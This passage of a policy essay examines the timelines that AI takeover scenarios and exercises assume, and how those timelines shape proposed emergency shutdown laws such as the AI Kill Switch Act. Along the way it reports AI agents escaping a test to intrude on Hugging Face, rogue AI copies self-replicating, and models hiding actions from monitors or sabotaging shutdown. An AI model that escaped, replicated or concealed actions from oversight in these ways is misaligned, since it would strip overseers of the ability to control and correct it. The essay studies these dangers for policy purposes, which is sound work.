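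Both writers are discussing how fast AI improves, and no revision between July 2025 and November 2026 used evidence about how quickly companies or governments respond. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and concludes that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when events take longer.

### The charge of dramatic convenience

Some of the intervals look as if they were chosen to suit a story. *AI 2027* covers mid-2025 to the end of 2026 in five chapters, then gives each month from January to October 2027 its own chapter. Each monthly chapter needs an event, but a real company would probably go some months without a major development. The theft comes in February, the algorithmic breakthroughs in March, the safety team's discovery in September and the leak in October.

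The turning points are also unusually clear. In the story, a committee decides humanity's future by 6 votes to 4. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a worrying run did not need to stop, and few people knew there was a decision to make. A crisis of a few weeks also holds a reader's attention better than a slow one like the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI took 83 days to email a public inbox.

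Critics also doubt the assumed pace of change outside computers. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes an objection that "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay complete social change. This is a good reason to doubt that factories could be making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. It doesn't necessarily give officials more time, because inertia slows governments too.

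However, a writer who cared only about drama would be unlikely to publish a fivefold range or admit to guesswork. Gwern never offered the one-month extinction as a forecast. The *AI 2027* team has also written a slow scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the team, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would then take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. *Plan A* shows that the group can write a story about slow progress, but not that it expects slow progress, because the scenario is a recommendation.

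The timing in the slowdown ending may owe more to the needs of the story than the timing in the race ending. In an essay that MIRI published, Harms considers the race ending the only realistic path and the slowdown ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles". If Harms is right, the few weeks in which OpenBrain regains control are the interval most open to doubt. AI Futures Project explains that it revisited the shutdown of Agent-4 in its 2026 scenario about competing AIs.

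Planners also have a legitimate use for fast scenarios. Engineers don't build flood defences for an average year, and if one future in five is as fast as *AI 2027* or faster, a government should be ready for it. The danger lies in combining several hard cases. Suppose a planner takes a one-in-five bad value for the doubling time, the detection lag and the execution time. If the three were independent, the chance of all of them being that bad would be

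*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008*

or less than 1%. They aren't independent, since an AI that is good at spreading would probably be good at hiding as well, so the true figure would be higher. But a scenario in which everything goes badly at once can be much less likely than any of its parts.

#### Do multiple scenarios avoid the problem?

The Centre for Future Generations used a method that relies less on a single plot. Its team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least 3-fold and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical scenarios, which it describes as "not predictive".

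This method reduces reliance on a single storyline, but it doesn't supply better intervals. People still choose which futures to keep. The team left out the case in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the peaceful case was unlikely. None of the nine questions covers how long a crisis lasts. The original list of 25 factors included a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, but the team cut it because they saw it as a cause of other things, mainly misaligned AI.

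### Scenarios and exercises that borrow from each other

Many of the sources aren't independent, so agreement between them is less reassuring. *AI 2027* drew on tabletop exercises, and AI Futures Project's exercise now starts from the scenario. Players begin in April 2027, after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The group starts there because it is the last moment in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

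The exercise takes four hours and most runs end with superintelligence, so the game has little room for two years in which nothing much happens. If the group then uses the session as evidence about how such a crisis would unfold, some of what it learns comes from the starting point and timetable it chose. The reasoning is only partly circular, since the earliest runs can't have used the published story. Players can also surprise the designers, and the group says the exercises forced it to be far more concrete.

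The written scenarios are also linked. Ånestrand reviewed *AI 2027* before publication and then wrote the *Rogue Replication Timeline* as a branch of it. Matt Chessen, presumably the same person who co-wrote RAND's report on the *Two Moonshots* exercise, also reviewed *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios and named *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and *AI and Leviathan* as examples of the standard it wanted. When another writer based an optimistic version on the group's story, AI Futures Project welcomed it as just what it had hoped for. The Centre for Future Generations drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and exchanged informal feedback with AI Futures Project.

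Such borrowing is common in small fields and isn't improper, but it means that if four of these sources allowed a government about a month, a planner shouldn't treat them as four separate estimates. In fact the sources disagree on timing, with entrenchment coming anywhere from within days to never. The assumptions they share are more basic, such as a leading AI company, a race with China and a crisis that starts suddenly enough to have a first day.

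### Would the number change if the plot didn't need it?

A reader can test any interval by imagining that the story no longer depends on it. If the author could then pick a very different number without contradicting anything else, the plot or the format probably determined the original one.

RAND's week between turns is arbitrary and could be changed freely. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, the company could have discovered the escape and announced it a month later, and only the plot would have to change. The time it takes to transfer Agent-2's weights is harder to change. A writer who wanted the transfer to last a week would have to make the file larger or the connection slower, and readers could object to either.

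Ånestrand's 45-day doubling time is only partly justified. The story needs enough rogue AIs to worry governments, but not 1.7 million, and Ånestrand expected larger effects before taking the size of the model into account. However, another expert could still defend a doubling time of three weeks or three months.

Among the intervals that look like forecasts, the Oversight Committee's timetable has the least support from evidence. If the whistleblower had leaked in June 2027, Agent-4 would not have existed yet. By January 2028, Agent-5 would already have won over the government, making the slowdown ending impossible. The story only works if the leak falls within a few months, and nothing in the forecasting models explains why a worried employee would act then.

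An interval that passes this check can still be wrong, because a guess can be careless even when the plot didn't influence it. An interval chosen to suit the plot can also turn out to be right by luck. The check works better before the writing starts. Authors could write down a range for each interval and what would change their minds, then publish both with the finished story. Readers could then see whether the plot used the extreme end of every range.

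## How assumed deadlines shape proposals for emergency powers

Anyone who drafts an emergency power has to assume how long officials will have to decide in a crisis, even if the available figures are poor. A court can hear the case first if there are several months, but only a machine can act within a few minutes. Accepting a scenario's timing therefore means accepting much of what it implies about who should be able to switch an AI off.

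### From the length of the window to the kind of power

| Decision window | What can act in time | What a government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | An automatic circuit-breaker | Human judgement about the case at hand |
| Hours | One official with pre-delegated authority | Consultation and most of the checking |
| Days | An executive order after departments consult each other | Public debate and a court's prior approval |
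| Weeks to months | A new law or a court ruling | Little, if the window really is that long |

A planner who underestimates the window gives up checks for nothing, and one who overestimates it gets a careful decision too late.

New laws usually take months. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill on AI shutdowns on 23 July 2026, and on 4 December, 134 days later, it still wasn't law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) blames the slow pace of legislating and President Trump's dislike of anything that could hinder the industry. In those 134 days, a population of rogue AIs that doubled every 45 days would have grown about eightfold. Congress can move faster after a disaster. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the AI population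 would still double in that time.

Slow institutions can still enable a fast response if they act before the crisis. For example, a law that takes a year to pass can let an official act within an hour or require a circuit-breaker that trips in a second.

### Deadlines in the research proposals

Gruetzemacher chooses between circuit-breakers and step-by-step escalation mainly by whether the AI is working against people, not by how little time they have. An accident stops once somebody breaks the links between the systems involved, but an adversary would adapt or wait for the circuit-breaker to reset. The circuit-breakers would include automatic kill switches inside a company, emergency shutdown powers for national regulators, and coordinated shutdowns in several countries.

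This leaves a gap for an AI that is both hostile and fast. If it became entrenched within hours, a series of approvals would take too long. Gruetzemacher does allow automatic triggers, with extreme thresholds, for cases where the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. Proposals might also need a standing rule for taking the harshest measures if nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. Such a rule would be dangerous, because a severe but ordinary communications failure could look much the same at first.

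Any automatic response needs a threshold, but Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want AI companies to write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare rapid, flexible containment. The call for rapid containment implies a short deadline, but they give no figure.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urge the US government to choose triggers for its emergency plans in advance. They also recommend regular drills, a clearer division of responsibility among agencies, and a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. They base this advice on scenarios, including one about loss of control in which one generation of AI makes research two to three times as fast and the next makes it about ten times as fast. Under competitive pressure, a company automates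 its research until nobody can control the process. The advice would be much the same if the acceleration were half as large, because disputes over responsibility would still delay the agencies' response.

The loss-of-control playbook by Stix and colleagues calls for emergency plans that are broad and easy to put into effect. It also warns that vague definitions could lead to "crying wolf" and make people sceptical of later alarms. The playbook therefore distinguishes three degrees of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and could mean human extinction. Much of the playbook concerns limiting what an AI can do, for example by giving it only the permissions its task requires. These limits are already in place when something goes wrong, so they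 don't depend on an estimate of how much time there will be to decide.

Ortega proposes a more specific deadline, which would require an AI company to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering an incident. The limit is a compromise between the company's need to find out what happened and the government's need to start containment. Other dangerous industries have similar rules. US nuclear plants have between 1 and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report an escaped organism. Airlines must report accidents immediately.

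Ortega would also require companies to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that it poses no unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. Staff could then compare the event with the document instead of debating under time pressure what "serious" means. Ortega acknowledges that companies would want to make as few claims as possible.

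The 24 hours start when the company discovers the incident, so the rule doesn't shorten the detection lag. OpenAI emailed Australia 29 days after it discovered the Medicare breach, and an equivalent rule there could have cut that delay to one day. But Ortega's proposal covers only models that companies have released to the public, so agents in internal tests could fall outside it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

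Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. This procedure suits an emergency in which officials have hours or days to act.

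The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things had happened:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

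An incident must have occurred, so a forecast of danger is not enough. But only the second trigger requires damage. An AI that hid one minor action from its monitor would satisfy the third trigger, though Stix and colleagues would probably call that a deviation. The order must be proportionate, and could be as mild as suspending one account.

The deadlines in the bill mostly apply to what happens around the decision.

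| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The Secretary decides whether to issue an order | No limit |
| The company confirms that it has complied | "As soon as practicable" |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| The Secretary replies | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal |
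| The company petitions a federal appeals court | 60 days after the order |
| The order expires | No expiry |

The 15-day reporting deadline doesn't fit well with an emergency power. In the earlier example, staff notice the escape on day 5 and a shutdown takes 3 days. If the AI is the company's own, attribution takes no time, and a company that used its full 15 days would report on day 20. The Secretary would then have 7 days to decide if entrenchment came on day 30, but if it came on day 14, the report would arrive 6 days after entrenchment. Under Ortega's 24-hour limit, the report would arrive on day 6, leaving 21 days to decide in the first case and 5 in the second. A shorter reporting deadline could therefore save two weeks without giving anyone more power over AI companies.

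The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no button to press and no direct access to companies' servers. This arrangement suits an AI that still runs on its operator's machines, but it would do nothing about copies on stolen computers, or about a model that somebody downloaded and launched, as in Ånestrand's scenario. The bill therefore works only if somebody notices the problem before the AI escapes or while its operator can still stop it.

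A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI, or about $1.4 million a day, so it would have good reason to obey. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court, but that would take time.

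#### An incident the bill might not cover

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face intrusion. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI named its own models. The incident therefore can't explain the draft's triggers or deadlines, though it helps to explain why the sponsors expected support for the bill.

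Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not cover the incident. All four triggers exclude red-teaming and other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. A government lawyer could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the internet. The model was also unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a new model for its entire first year, though the Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

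### Other proposals for stopping dangerous models

Several other proposals made by early December 2026 would let a government halt an AI. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act includes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act became law, but that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

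If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, its ordinary safeguards would take effect in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so on that forecast the Act's emergency power would be almost the only part in force during the riskiest period. Without inspectors or test results, an official deciding whether to use that power would have less evidence. The date when such AI arrives therefore affects emergency powers, because it determines how much routine oversight exists when a crisis comes.

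Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. A regulator that reviews a model before release can take weeks without letting a crisis get worse. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, with government evaluators testing models before companies use them even internally. A review at release would come too late for an unreleased model that escapes from its developer's own tests, as happened in July. The company would then have to stop the model, or a government would need some emergency power to do so.

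The original FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Unlike the trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, this one allows action before any harm occurs, but someone must estimate a deadline to decide whether a risk is imminent. An AI population that doubles every 45 days might not seem imminently dangerous until it is already very large.

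States may get emergency powers too. Advisers to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the federal and California governments both held such powers, an official in one might wait for the other to act, or a company might receive conflicting orders. Wasil and colleagues' advice to settle responsibilities beforehand would apply between governments as well as within them.

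Bills also differ in what happens if officials miss a deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the government 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government didn't finish in time, the company could release the model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a shutdown stays in force if a petition goes unanswered. Both rules are reasonable for their purposes, since the first protects companies from a slow agency and the second protects the public from a hasty restart, but an understaffed agency's delays would work in its favour only under the second.

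| Proposal | Who could stop an AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | After one of four kinds of incident |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | On serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | On imminent catastrophic risk |
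| California's recommendations | The state | In an emergency |

### Where the proposed deadlines come from

There is no evidence directly linking most of these powers to a scenario or exercise. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor its sponsors' press release refers to one. The bill's definition of "loss-of-control scenario" closely resembles the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier bill, so its use of the phrase is weak evidence of such a link. Both definitions include an AI that acts against its instructions, changes its safety rules without permission or subverts oversight.

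The 60-day limit for going to court is common in US administrative law and has nothing to do with how fast an AI spreads. The 48-hour, 5-day and 15-day periods also look like ordinary drafting choices, though the bill doesn't explain them. Ortega justifies the 24-hour rule by comparison with other industries, and supporters of the SAFE AI Act and California's recommendations cite real incidents in which models escaped from tests.

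Wasil and colleagues derive their recommendations from scenarios, and Gruetzemacher links each type of response to a type of event. Neither approach requires an exact doubling time. Scenarios may also have influenced lawmakers indirectly, by convincing them that some emergencies would move too fast for normal procedure, but the bills alone aren't enough to confirm that.

### What it costs to wait a day

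Officials can roughly work out whether to act immediately or check first. Suppose a day's investigation would settle whether an alarm is real. Officials can shut the AI down now, or wait and shut it down only if the investigation confirms the danger.

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of a shutdown, *L* the damage so far if it is real, and *g* the factor by which the damage grows in a day. Acting now costs *C* whether or not the alarm is real, plus *L* if it is, so the expected cost is *C + pL*. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false. If it is real, the damage rises to *gL* and officials still have to pay for the shutdown, so the expected cost of waiting is *p(gL + C)*. Acting at once is cheaper when

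*(1 − p)C < pL(g − 1)*

The left side is the expected cost of an unnecessary shutdown, and the right side is the expected extra damage from waiting.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, and that the shutdown and the damage so far would each cost $10 billion. The left side is then $9 billion. If the damage doubles every 45 days, *g* is about 1.016 and a day's delay costs about $16 million on average, so officials should wait. If it doubles every six hours, *g* is 16 and the delay costs $15 billion, so they should act on the same evidence.

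When the shutdown does as much damage as has occurred so far, the condition simplifies to *p > 1/g*, so officials would have to be more than 1/g sure.

| Doubling time | Growth in one day | Chance needed to justify acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.016-fold | 98% |
| 7 days | 1.1-fold | 91% |
| 1 day | 2-fold | 50% |
| 6 hours | 16-fold | 6% |
| 50 minutes | About 470 million-fold | About 1 in 470 million |

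The 50-minute row would justify a shutdown on almost any rumour, which is a good reason to distrust it. Growth would hit limits on computing power and money long before the day was over. The six-hour row is also somewhat doubtful, because no one has observed a rogue population growing at that rate for a whole day.

A faster investigation changes how sure officials must be before acting as much as slower growth would. If they could check the alarm in one hour, damage that doubled every six hours would grow by only about 12%. They would then need to be 89% sure to act without checking, rather than 6%. Having investigators on call and immediate access to a company's logs could therefore remove much of the need to act on suspicion. These preparations would also be useful if the emergency turned out to be slow.

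Officials can also take measures short of a full shutdown. With a 45-day doubling time and the other numbers unchanged, a measure that would work as well as a shutdown is worth taking at once if it costs less than about $17 million. Isolating a single cluster might qualify if the AI hasn't left it. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act make sense for this reason, as long as the mild ones stop the harm.

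The formula understates the case for speed in two situations. The first is when the AI spreads and makes a shutdown more expensive, because the formula treats that cost as fixed. If the cost also doubled every six hours, a $10 billion shutdown would cost $160 billion a day later. A 10% chance of having to pay that is an expected cost of $16 billion, so acting now would be cheaper even without counting the damage. The second is when the AI becomes entrenched during that day, because officials could then no longer stop it at any price.

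However, the formula assumes that a shutdown would work. If copies of the AI have already escaped, a shutdown order to one company might cost $10 billion and leave most of the danger in place.

### The case for having fast powers ready

The best practical argument for preparing emergency powers in advance is what happened in June 2026, when the US government had none ready. After learning that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5 to find security flaws and learn how to exploit them, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that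 month.

Officials acted quickly, but export law did not suit the problem. It is meant to keep technology from reaching foreigners, and an American could have exploited this security flaw just as well. A suitable law might have let officials disable the dangerous capability and leave the rest of the service running. Lieu's office calls the use of export law awkward, and the new bill would give the government a list of narrower measures. In this case, writing the power into law in advance could have made the response milder as well as faster.

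Companies can't always be relied on to shut down their own systems. Lieu's office points out that no rule requires them to keep a working shutdown mechanism. AP reports that the accord leading AI companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as safety audits. A company also has reasons to hope an alarm is false, because a shutdown would mean losing revenue and falling behind competitors. An outside official who saw the alert OpenAI's staff received in June might have been more willing to stop the run.

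### How overstated urgency invites abuse

The table of probabilities also shows that an official could make a shutdown easier to justify by exaggerating how fast the damage grows. The official needs near certainty if people believe that the damage doubles every 45 days, but a 6% chance is enough if they believe it doubles every six hours. Someone who wanted to close a company for other reasons could choose a short doubling time instead of inventing evidence against its AI, and at the start of a crisis nobody could prove the figure wrong. An honest official who had recently taken part in an exercise with a one-day deadline could also assume too short a doubling time without noticing.

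The concern is plausible. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Schiff told The Verge that this was "a hostile, dictatorial kind of an act", according to AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance*. The dispute was over the terms on which the government could buy AI, not a rogue system, and the export controls in June may have been an honest response to a real flaw. But a government feuding with an AI company would find a broad shutdown power useful, and Schiff's bill would let a federal regulator refuse companies permission to release models.

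The third trigger in the Kill Switch Act would be particularly easy to misuse. AI agents often take shortcuts and sometimes hide them, so an official who searched a company's logs could probably find an action that one of its models had concealed. The proportionality requirement would help, but the Secretary who issued the order would also be the first to judge a complaint about it, and the order would stay in force in the meantime.

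Unnecessary shutdowns would harm safety as well as companies. Hospitals and businesses might lose services they depend on, and after a few false alarms officials and the public could start ignoring real ones. Companies that feared a shutdown might also report fewer incidents, leaving the government with less information about when to use its new emergency powers.

Still, refusing to create new emergency powers wouldn't remove the temptation to abuse power, because officials can stretch a broad older law, as the June order shows. A new law at least lets legislators decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and what the government must do afterwards.

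### Safeguards that cost no time

Several limits on an emergency power would not delay its first use. Legislators could write narrow triggers in advance, for example, which might even save time by giving officials less to argue about. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, but somebody still has to know what evidence triggers it and whether the procedure has ever worked in a test. A trigger such as "the model copied its weights to a machine outside the company" is easier to check than "the model concealed an intention".

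Narrow triggers can miss an event that nobody foresaw. The exclusion for structured testing, for example, presumably protects companies that deliberately provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, but it might also have protected the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The exclusion would be harder to abuse, and just as quick to apply, if it ended automatically when an AI reached systems whose owners hadn't agreed to take part.

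Orders could also expire automatically. In US courts, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side generally lasts no more than 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. An AI shutdown order might last three days, or however long a competent investigation needs, and then lapse unless officials produced new evidence.

A mistaken emergency order costs less if it expires. If expiry cut the cost of a false alarm in the earlier calculation from $10 billion to $1 billion, the probability of a real threat needed to justify acting at once would fall from 6% to below 1% with a six-hour doubling time, and from 98% to 87% with a 45-day one. A short order would therefore be easier to justify in a fast emergency, but would still require strong evidence in a slow one.

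An expiry date could be dangerous against an AI that resists, because the AI could hide until the order lapsed. Gruetzemacher's rule of waiting for verification is compatible with an expiry date if officials can renew the order, but renewal has to be more than a formality. When Congress passed the Patriot Act, it gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A judge or an independent panel would probably review a renewal more strictly than the official who issued the order. The review could take place while the shutdown was in force, so it would give the AI no extra time.

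The AI Kill Switch Act would already provide for later review by letting companies go to court and requiring a report to Congress. But the bill sets no deadline for that report, and a company could wait months for a ruling on an order that never expires. Legislators could require a public explanation within 30 days, with secret details removed, and compensation for customers if an order had no reasonable basis. Having to pay might make officials hesitate, so compensation should depend on whether they acted reasonably on what they knew, not on whether the alarm proved real.

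The order itself could state the assumed doubling time, the chance that the alarm was real and the expected cost of the shutdown. An official could write these estimates down in a few minutes, and reviewers could later compare them with the logs. An official who had claimed that the damage was doubling every six hours, when it was doubling every six weeks, would have to explain the basis for that estimate.
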